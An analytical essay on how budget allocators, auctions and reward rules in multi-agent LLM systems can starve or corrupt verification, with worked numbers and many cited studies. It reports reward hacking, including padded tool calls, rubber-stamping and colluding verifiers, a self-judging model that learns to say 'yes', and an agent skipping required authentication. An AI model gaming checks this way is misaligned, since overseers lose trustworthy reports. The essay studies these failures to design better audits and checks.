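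None of SHARP's workers is a dedicated verifier, and the shortcut could give verifiers the wrong credit. If two verifiers catch the same error, removing either one changes nothing, so the shortcut gives both zero credit, and an allocator that relied on it might drop both. The full Shapley value would give each half the credit. If the error were caught only when both reported it, the shortcut would instead credit each with the whole benefit. Masking can also miss the value of an objection that has already led a worker to correct its answer, because the correction stays in the record after the objection is masked.

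### Needless calls, padded messages and agreeable verifiers

Zhang's survey of reinforcement learning for agent teams describes several ways components earn reward without helping. If the reward counts successful tool calls, agents make redundant calls, much as Kimi's orchestrator started useless subagents when it was rewarded for starting them. If a judge scores the messages between agents, the agents write longer messages.

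Small differences in the reward formula determine whether a worker gains by making extra easy tool calls. SHARP includes a reward for valid tool calls. The main formula in *Who Deserves the Reward?* averages the calls' scores, so ten easy calls earn no more than one. The pseudocode, as printed, adds the scores, which would make ten calls worth ten times as much. Two other systems that Zhang describes reward a tool call only if it contributes to a good final outcome. Under that rule, a worker that reruns a test it has already passed would gain nothing, although the resources it used would still appear to have gone to checking.

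Zhang uses the term "verifier collusion" for cases where a worker and a verifier from the same model family drift together until the verifier's score carries no information. This can happen without any plan between them. A worker rewarded for approvals learns to exploit the verifier's mistakes. If the two share weights, each update to the worker also changes the verifier, and both may come to treat the same errors as plausible.

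The survey gives no measurements of how often tool padding, message padding or collusion happens, or how much damage it does. Its main remedy for collusion is to test critics on separate benchmarks, which reveals the drift but doesn't prevent it. One project, CriticLean, trains its critic against Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, so the critic's standard doesn't change as the worker changes. A rising approval rate could come from collusion or from improvement in the worker, and giving the verifier the same set of known faulty answers throughout training would distinguish the two.

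### Do components ask for too much?

An allocator that funds components according to their requests gives them an incentive to request more than they need, at least if they learn from the result. Suppose a worker and a verifier each need 50,000 tokens, and the allocator divides 90,000 in proportion to their requests. If both request what they need, each gets 45,000. If the worker requests 100,000 instead, it gets 60,000 and the verifier gets 30,000.

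In the available measurements, however, models usually underestimate the budget they need. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) asked six models to predict how many tokens they would need to fix software issues. All six predicted too few, between 3% and 67% of the number they used. Agents in *BAGEN* also usually underestimated the budget they still needed. But these models had no budget to win, and nobody had trained them to win one. The results measure errors in self-knowledge and provide little evidence of how a component would behave after being rewarded for large requests.

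Fradkin and Krishnan also turned the predictions into bids for work. The bid was the lowest payment at which a model would expect to break even:

$$b=\frac{\text{token cost}+2(1-p)}{p}$$

where $p$ is the stated chance of success and 2 is the penalty in dollars for failing. A model won if its bid was below a random price between $0 and $1. The three models below had the same success rate, 80.6%:

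| Model | Stated chance of success | Tokens predicted | Tokens used | Auctions won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 1,801 | 55,969 | 84.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 14,774 | 35,820 | 28.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 2,909 | 25,036 | 5.4% |

Ignoring token costs, a stated 63.2% chance of success gives a bid of $1.16, which is above any price on offer, while 92.9% gives $0.15. An accurate 80.6% would have given $0.48. Gemini's overconfidence therefore won it work that equally able models lost, and Gemini also earned the largest profit. Showing the models their past results improved their predictions but barely changed average profit, which was $0.082 per task with those results and $0.085 without them.

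Another approach is to predict each agent's cost and performance instead of asking the agent for them. *IEMAS* (2026) describes an auction for matching tasks to agents in which the platform makes these predictions before the auction runs.

### Eurisko, the bucket brigade and the Hayek machine

AI researchers faced the problem of rewarding components for their contributions long before language models. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko (1983) searched for new heuristics and gave each one a worth, which rose when the heuristic contributed to a valuable discovery. One heuristic reached a very high worth by listing itself as a discoverer of other heuristics' finds. A verifier that earned credit for every success it had approved could similarly gain credit by approving everything.

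In John Holland's bucket brigade, from the same decade, the components are rules that bid for the right to act. Each rule pays its bid to the rule that acted before it and receives the next rule's bid. Reward at the end of a task can therefore reach the steps that prepared for it, including a check. But many rules in Holland's systems were active at once and shared the reward. According to *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000), a rule could therefore profit just by being active when the reward arrived, even if it had done harm.

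Miller and Drexler (1988), in *The Agoric Papers*, proposed organising software as a market, which they called an agoric system. A program in such a market can get a check if it pays for one, so checking depends on having a buyer that the error would harm.

Eric Baum's Hayek machine added strict property rights. In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots*, Baum reports that prices in the first version came to estimate future reward. In the later version, by Baum and Durdanovic, one agent at a time owns the whole problem. It buys the problem from the previous owner at auction, acts, collects any reward, and sells the problem to the next bidder. All trades are voluntary, and every payment goes to another agent. Under these rules, a new agent that trades sensibly can make money only by increasing what the whole system earns.

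Baum and Durdanovic's economy of agents learned to solve almost all random block-stacking problems with target stacks 200 blocks high. When they chose winners at random, with probability proportional to their bids, instead of always choosing the highest bidder, the economy never got past six blocks. When they allowed money to be created from nothing, the agents learned to collect it without solving anything. They also taxed the agents for computation, and anything more than a tiny tax made the economy collapse into nearly random behaviour. A scaffold that charges its components for tokens risks the same collapse.

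### How an honest verifier loses a bid

*Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds the bucket brigade with language models. In its mathematics experiment, three agents bid to write a solution. Three verifiers then bid against each other and a submitter, which ends the run if it wins. After a check, three refiners bid against each other and the submitter to improve the solution. The language models stay frozen, and small trained networks set the bids.

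Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns nothing, and a draft is right 80% of the time. The submitter will pay up to 0.80 for the draft. A perfect verifier costs 0.02 to run. A draft it approves is worth 1, and a draft it rejects is worth 0.50, because a refiner can repair half of the rejected drafts. The verifier can therefore resell the draft for 0.90 on average, so it can bid up to 0.88 and outbid the submitter.

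If the verifier pays 0.80 for a draft, it makes 0.18 when it approves the draft and loses 0.32 when it finds an error. It still gains 0.08 on average, but all its income comes from approvals. A rival that approves everything can resell every draft for 1 as long as buyers trust its approvals, so it can bid up to 0.98 and outbid the honest verifier. The rival fails only after buyers learn that its approvals are worth 0.80. To learn this, buyers need to know which verifier approved each draft and whether the answer was right, which they can't know if the grader misses the errors.

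An honest verifier can also lose money if it has too few customers. A lone refiner could offer almost nothing for rejected drafts, which would lower the verifier's average resale price to 0.80. That would not cover the verifier's costs, even though the check would still be worth 0.08 to the system. Gemp and colleagues saw a similar failure in a simulated chain of translators. With only one agent for each step, buyers paid so little that the agents before them went bankrupt and the market collapsed. All the bidding methods the researchers tried reached high success rates when four agents competed for each step.

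The mathematics market, which had competition among both verifiers and refiners, worked well:

| Method | Accuracy | Refinements per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 69.2% | 0 |
| Always refine once | 70.5% | 1 |
| Always refine twice | 71.8% | 2 |
| Prompted orchestrator | 72.6% | 0.24 |
| Auction | 74.8% | 0.28 |

The agents learned their bids from problems with known answers, so unreliable approvals could show up as losses. The cost column counts refinements but not verifications, so it can't show how often a verifier won. The way bidders learned also affected results in a separate market for research questions, where one learning method reached 73.4% and another reached only 40.0% because its agents kept bidding too low as competition increased.

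Auctions based on stated confidence have a simpler weakness. *Agora* (2026) describes one that scores each agent by

$$b=\hat p^{\gamma}-\beta C$$

where $\hat p$ is the agent's confidence, $C$ its relative cost in money and time, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are settings. Take $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0.2$. A verifier that runs the tests has a cost of 0.5 and honestly reports 70% confidence, for a score of 0.60. One that only skims the code has a cost of 0.1 and reports 95%, for a score of 0.93. *Agora* calibrates confidence before using it. If the skimming verifier is really right 60% of the time, its score drops to 0.58 and the honest one wins. But with $\beta$ at 0.3, the skimming verifier wins 0.57 to 0.55 even after calibration. Correcting the confidence removes the penalty for honesty and leaves the question of how much accuracy is worth.

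Other rules penalize thoroughness. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) uses each agent's plan as its bid and penalizes longer plans. Adding a verification step to a plan therefore worsens the bid unless the plan's estimated value rises by at least as much as the penalty.

A verifier that is rarely needed can also go bankrupt in markets that charge rent. In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) built a version of the Hayek machine from frozen language models with different prompts, including planners, executors and verifiers. Agents pay rent between tasks, and the system deletes any whose wealth falls below zero. With Llama-3.1-8B, the best population scored 57.0% on mathematics problems and the average over runs was 43.9%, compared with 51.9% for a single unrestricted agent.

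Suppose a verifier in such a market starts with 10 units of wealth, pays 1 unit of rent per task, and is needed in 5% of tasks. It has a 57% chance of getting no work in its first 11 tasks and going bankrupt before it makes a check.

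## Rules that protect spending on checks

An allocator can starve a check for several reasons, and a rule that removes one of them may do nothing about the others.

| Rule | Cause of starvation it addresses | What the developer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Target the checks | Checks look like poor value because most run where nothing is wrong | Work to predict where errors are |
| Audit a random sample of runs | The allocator has stopped checking and has no recent evidence | Some checks that find nothing |
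| Reward the checking itself | The grader misses the errors that checks prevent | Work to write rules or collect true outcomes |
| Reserve part of the budget | The worker uses up the budget first | Tokens the worker could have used |

### Choosing which results to check

If nine workers vote yes or no on each question and a scaffold can check about a quarter of the results, one plausible rule is to check the closest votes. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026) calculated when this rule works in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*. In their model, each worker is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in 10% of cases the workers share a flawed source and are wrong far more often. Whenever a result is checked, the majority's answer is replaced by that of a verifier that is wrong 2% of the time. The table gives the share of final answers that are wrong, counting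 5–4 and 6–3 splits as close votes.

| Worker error with a flawed source | No checks | Random checks | Close votes | Largest expected gain first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11.57% | 9.06% | 7.93% | 7.93% |
| 90% | 11.75% | 9.41% | 9.98% | 6.73% |

In the second row, a flawed source often leads all nine workers to the same wrong answer. By the model's formulas, unanimous answers are wrong 24% of the time, 5–4 splits 21% and 6–3 splits only 4%. Checking a unanimous answer removes about 22 percentage points of error, and checking a 6–3 split removes 2. To rank checks by how much error they remove, an allocator needs the error rate at each vote margin. It can estimate those rates only if it sometimes checks unanimous answers, which a close-vote rule never does.

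The verifier also needs evidence that is independent of the workers' source. If it is always wrong when that source is flawed, checking every case in the first row's setting gives 11.80% error, slightly worse than no checks. Checking only the 5–4 splits, about 8% of cases, gives 10.39%. These are exact calculations about simulated votes, so they show that such results can occur but not how often.

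*SWE-VERIFIER* tests targeting on real coding agents. In its pilot, MiniMax-M2.7 worked through the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. At each checked step the agent proposed several actions, and the same model chose which one to run.

| Steps checked | Share of steps | Issues resolved | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Every step, three options | 100% | 76.2% | 2.16 |
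| Every step, five options | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |
| Every fifth step, five options | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| Steps that fix the code, five options | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| Closing steps, five options | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |

The pilot ran each checking rule only once, and the unchecked agent's results varied by about 1.4 points between runs, so its results are too noisy to rank the rules by accuracy. They do show that checking everything doubled the cost for little or no gain.

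The full system uses a trained model with 4 billion parameters to score each action the agent proposes. The agent proposes alternatives only when the score is low, which happened at 3.43% of steps. This raised the resolution rate from 75.47% to 77.20% at 1.09 times the original cost. When MiniMax instead judged its own options at every step, its resolution rate was 75.27% at 3.35 times the original cost. The gain from the trained model is not much larger than the variation between runs, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved by a similar amount, from 72.60% to 74.27%, even though the trained model had not seen its actions in training.

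The 3.43% understates the amount of checking, because the small model reads every proposed action and the cost figures count its work as free. Still, more intervention could do harm. On 202 issues with more variable results, one version of the verifier reached 72.28% when it intervened at 0.47% of steps. Intervening at every step lowered that to 67.16%, below the unchecked agent's 68.48%, so an allocator would have been right to cut that verifier's interventions to almost nothing.

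Other systems choose how thorough a check to run. Jenq and Shen (2026), in *BudgetVerify*, trained a router to make this choice for answers to questions about company accounts. The router accepts the answer, has a model look for obvious slips, or has the model solve the question again and compare the results. Across six models, it generally used fewer tokens than a fixed level of checking to reach the same accuracy. In some settings it matched or beat the accuracy of running the most thorough check on every answer, probably because it left correct answers alone.

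Jenq and Shen ran all three options on every training question, so the router's training data included results for checks it hadn't chosen. This takes more compute but removes the bias against rarely used checks. The training labels could introduce another bias, because each question is labeled with the option that scored best after a penalty for tokens used. Suppose the thorough check would correct 30% of a group of similar answers, leave the rest unchanged, and subtract 0.1 from the score each time. Checking the whole group would raise the average score by 0.2. But the best label for 70% of those answers is "no check", so a router that picks the most likely label would check none of them. The measured routers often came close to the accuracy of the most thorough check, so any such loss was probably small in those experiments.

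### Random audits

A random audit is a check that a scaffold runs on randomly chosen cases, regardless of what the allocator would have decided. Random selection matters because the allocator's own choices distort the comparison between checked and unchecked runs. In the earlier example, checking looked harmful because the orchestrator checked mostly hard tasks. With random selection, both groups contain the same mix of tasks. Checked runs would then succeed 76% of the time and unchecked runs 70%, a true difference of 6 percentage points.

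Comparing success rates with and without a check can take thousands of runs. An audit needs fewer runs because it applies the check to finished work, records the verdict without acting on it, and compares the verdict with the grader's result. Each audited run shows both what happened without the check and whether the check would have caught a mistake.

Suppose an ordinary run uses a million tokens, a check uses 100,000, and the check would catch an error in 2% of runs. Auditing 5% of runs adds 0.5% to the token bill. The number of audits needed for a 95% chance of at least one catch is

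$$N=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-0.02)}\approx 148$$

At a 5% audit rate, that takes about 3,000 runs, and the audits use as many tokens as 15 ordinary runs. A usable estimate of the catch rate takes more runs. If 500 audits produced ten catches, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 3.7%.

*IMMACULATE* (2026) uses the same formula to audit companies that might secretly run a different computation from the one a customer paid for. The required number of audits doesn't depend on the total number of requests, so a busy system can audit a much smaller fraction of its requests. But a silent audit doesn't show whether the worker could have repaired the error, and it counts an error the check catches only if the grader also recognises it.

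An allocator or payment rule that learns from audits must give each audited result extra weight to account for unaudited cases. At a 5% audit rate, each result counts 20 times, so a few unusual ones can change the estimate a lot. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) replayed audits at rates from 5% to 100% and found that payments to agents varied much more as audits became rarer, consistent with a theory in which variance grows as one over the audit rate.

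The audits also have to continue after a worker is replaced. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows mathematically that a judge's error rates can depend on the runs it reads, so a developer can't in general carry them over from one agent to another.

If nothing changes, the audit rate can fall as evidence accumulates. *Test-Time Scaling via Budgeted Multi-Attribute Verification* (Xue, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that divides checks among candidate answers, each of which must pass several criteria. It mostly checks the answers that look easiest to certify. But if any available pair of answer and criterion has been checked fewer than $\sqrt{t+1}/D$ times before check $t+1$, where $D$ is the number of pairs, the algorithm checks the least examined pair next. This rule ensures that no available pair goes unexamined indefinitely, and it forces at most $\sqrt{t}+D$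 of the first $t$ checks. With 12 answers and four criteria, that is at most 148 of the first 10,000 checks and 1,048 of the first million, so the forced share shrinks towards zero.

The small share is deliberate. On 100 school arithmetic questions, spreading checks evenly over all answers and criteria certified almost nothing when the budget was small, because there was too little evidence about any one answer. Xue and colleagues' guarantee assumes that each answer's average scores stay fixed, so a constant audit rate would be safer in a scaffold whose worker keeps changing.

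### Rewarding the check itself

More audits can't correct a grader that misses the errors. In that case the developer has to change what earns reward.

*VeriCUA* trains a judge to decide whether an agent has completed a task on a computer. The judge can give a verdict from recorded screenshots or first ask a separate model, called the probe, to inspect the live computer. In one example, the task was to add notes to every slide of a presentation, so one slide without notes would prove failure. The trained judge had the probe look for such a slide and then stopped. GPT-5.4, working from a prompt, asked for a comparison of every slide and never reached a verdict.

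The reward compares the judge's verdict with the result of a program that tests the task's true outcome:

| Verdict | Without a probe | With a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.0 | +0.7 |
| Wrong | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| Unresolved or unreadable | −1.0 | −1.0 |

Let $p$ be the chance that a verdict from screenshots is right and $q$ the chance after probing. The expected rewards are $1.7p-0.7$ and $q-0.3$, so probing earns more when

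$$q>1.7p-0.4$$

If screenshots alone give the right verdict 70% of the time, the probe has to raise that above 79% to earn more than a direct verdict. Once $p$ exceeds about 82%, even a perfect probe earns less. Under these values, some checks that would remove real errors earn less than skipping them, and a developer with more to lose from a wrong verdict would need to penalize wrong verdicts more heavily. When $p$ is below 57%, probing earns more even if it doesn't improve the verdict at all.

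The trained judge, with 4 billion parameters, agreed with the true outcome 74.08% of the time on average over three benchmarks, compared with 68.72% for GPT-5.4 with worked examples, and used 47.6–59.8% fewer probe tokens. The benefit for workers is less certain. A worker trained on the trained judge's verdicts solved 47.14% of 280 tasks at least once in four attempts, compared with 45.71% for one trained on an untrained judge's verdicts, a difference of four tasks.

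Sometimes a developer can't measure the harm a check prevents but does know which actions require one. Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, consider an agent that makes telephone calls for people. The agent may settle a billing dispute faster by skipping required authentication, so a reward for settled disputes would favour skipping it. Their method keeps the reward for the outcome and adds a program that examines each action. The program penalises the agent for breaking a rule, such as by acting before verifying a precondition, and credits it for carrying out the required step.

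The extra signal also helps when every attempt at a task fails or every attempt succeeds. The outcomes then provide no signal for training methods that compare attempts, but the penalties still separate attempts that followed the rules from those that didn't.

Li and Shi tested the penalty on real command-line tasks with a model of 4 billion parameters. Harmful actions fell from 3.71 to 0.66 per attempt. The model solved 9.7% of tasks with the penalty and 12.2% without it, a difference within the variation between training runs. It also took about three times as many productive actions with the penalty, so it hadn't avoided penalties by doing less. Because success rates were so low, the test is weak evidence of how the penalty would affect a capable agent.

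In a separate experiment, an agent trained with a penalty but no outcome reward did learn to do nothing, and success fell to zero in every training run. Li and Shi also had to show the agent a few scripted examples of compliant behaviour early in training, because a credit can't reinforce a check that the agent never tries.

A rule of this kind can establish that the agent ran the tests but not that it understood the results, so an agent could get the credit by running tests and ignoring the results. Li and Shi warn that if a learned judge of compliance replaces the fixed program, the agent can exploit the judge.

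### Scoring a verifier against the truth

If a verifier earns reward when it agrees with the worker, the easiest way to earn it is to approve everything. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes an extreme case in which one model writes responses, judges them against a list of requirements, and trains on its own judgments. The reward rises whether the responses improve or the judgments become more lenient. In the simplest version, the model learned to answer "yes" to almost every requirement, and its score on IFEval, an instruction-following test, fell by about 19 points over 400 training steps.

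Scoring verdicts against the true outcome removes that incentive, but a verifier can still score well without checking if most of the work is correct. If the worker is right 90% of the time, a verifier that approves everything is also right 90% of the time. A verifier that catches half the errors and wrongly rejects 5% of correct work is right 90.5% of the time, so checking raises its score by only half a percentage point. On a test set where half the work is wrong, the same two verifiers score 50% and 72.5%.

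*PROVE* (2026) found this problem in a game where two agents are supposed to verify each other's work over many turns. An agent that refuses to accept work without evidence is marked wrong whenever the work was right, which happens more often as its partner improves. Accurate feedback therefore teaches both agents to approve without looking. *PROVE* addresses this with a reward that ranks verdicts by the evidence behind them. *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026) similarly warns that rewarding an image verifier only for its verdict lets it score well by guessing or following superficial patterns, even when the labels are correct. It instead uses boxes drawn around the relevant parts of the image, which a fixed rule can score.

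### Reserved shares

A reserve is part of the budget that the worker can't use. It prevents an allocator from cutting a check's budget to zero, and it protects late checks from a worker that overruns its own budget.

*Bounded Autonomy* (2026) describes one way to enforce such a reserve, as a defence against attacks that trick an agent into wasting tokens. A program outside the agent keeps tokens for ordinary work separate from tokens for recovery. If a request for ordinary work needs more tokens than the ordinary pool has left, the program suspends the work and never draws on the recovery pool. An agent can't get a second allocation by restarting or changing its name. A scaffold could protect tokens for a final check in the same way.

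When a budget is too small for both the work and the check, reserving tokens for the check leaves the worker with too few. If an agent has 100,000 tokens and reserves 30,000 for checking, a worker that needs 90,000 has to stop at 70,000, and the check examines an unfinished job. The scaffold therefore needs a rule for releasing part of the reserve when finishing the job is worth more than checking it.

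In the earlier two-component example, underestimating the check lowered quality from 0.899 to 0.863. Guaranteeing the check 10% of the budget raises quality to 0.881, which recovers about half the loss. If the check were useless, the same guarantee would lower quality from 0.855 to 0.840.

Fixed shares also work badly when needs vary. In *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose*, Dev, Basak and colleagues (2026) studied a travel assistant whose components share the traveller's money instead of tokens, and tried reserving a fixed share of that money for attractions. When the budget was at most 10% above the cost of the cheapest workable trip, raising the reserve from 5% to 30% increased the share of requests that led to a plan over a limit from 1% to 43%. ZEBRA's solver estimates each phase's needs before a run instead of using a fixed share, but it can then give too little to a check whose value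 it underestimates.

### A fresh test and what it rejects

The travel study also shows that a check can fail even when it always runs. Dev and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon the assistant's planning tools and a rule that each trip must have at least a 90% chance of staying within the traveller's budget. Prices were uncertain, so the agents could test a plan on 2,000 simulated sets of prices. Between 15% and 30% of the plans they released broke the rule, usually by a small margin.

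Adding a verifier lowered this rate by at most 2 points, because the verifier used the same 2,000 sets of prices as the agent. An agent that adjusts a plan until it just passes will tend to choose one that happened to do well on those prices, so the plan is likely to pass again when checked against them.

Dev and colleagues then tested the agents' plans on 2,000 new sets of prices, allowing an overrun in at most 8.85% of them to leave room for chance. This removed the overruns, but the agents then produced valid plans for only 32–41% of the requests that had a workable plan, down from 61–69%. For each agent, the test rejected between 47 and 66 plans that a much larger simulation accepted. Most of the agents' plans were too close to the limit to pass a test with a safety margin.

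The agents could not revise a rejected plan, which made the test's drawbacks look larger than they need to be. Dev and colleagues' own orchestrator, an ordinary program, responds to a failed test by trying cheaper plans until one passes. It found a valid plan for every request that had one. When they switched off the fresh test, 22% of the plans it released broke the limit. The test prevented those failures without losing any valid plans because each rejection led to another attempt.

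A fresh sample can't correct a faulty model of prices. When real prices varied 25% more than the simulation assumed, only 0.7% of the orchestrator's plans stayed within the limit.

### Do floors waste the budget on weak verifiers?

A rule that guarantees resources for checking does so even when the checker is bad. One TeamBench verifier approved 77% of the work that failed, and its team did better without it. According to *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a verifier and a retry that draw on the worker's budget have to reduce failures by at least as much as the worker would have with the same tokens. The rule doesn't include this condition, which even a verifier that catches many errors can fail to meet.

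Repeating a weak check may not help. Suppose a verifier approves half of all wrong answers. If every wrong answer has the same 50% chance of approval, three independent checks all approve it only 12.5% of the time. But if half the wrong answers are convincing and pass 90% of the time, while the rest pass 10% of the time, all three checks approve 36.5% of wrong answers, and all five of five checks approve about 30%. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves more generally that when approval rates differ between answers, repeated checks need not keep reducing false accepts at a steady rate.

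The objection is much stronger against a large reserve than against a small audit. In the two-component example, the 10% reserve gained 0.018 if the check was undervalued and lost 0.016 if it was useless, so it was worthwhile only if the check had at least a 46% chance of being undervalued. The allocator described earlier might abandon a useful check after a few unlucky trials, which is called the hot stove effect. An audit that forces the abandoned check on 5% of runs loses 0.025 points per run on average if the check is bad, but rediscovering a good check gains a full point per run. If we ignore the time needed to learn, the audit is worthwhile when the abandoned check has more than about a 2.4% chance of being good.

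A developer can also use the protected tokens for a different kind of checking. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, repeated independent votes used more tokens than any other method compared, including a coordinated group of verifiers that directed later checks to the most likely defects. If audits against a thorough grader repeatedly show that a verifier catches no errors except ones the worker could have avoided with fewer tokens, the developer should cancel the verifier's reserve and keep a small audit in case the worker or the tasks change.
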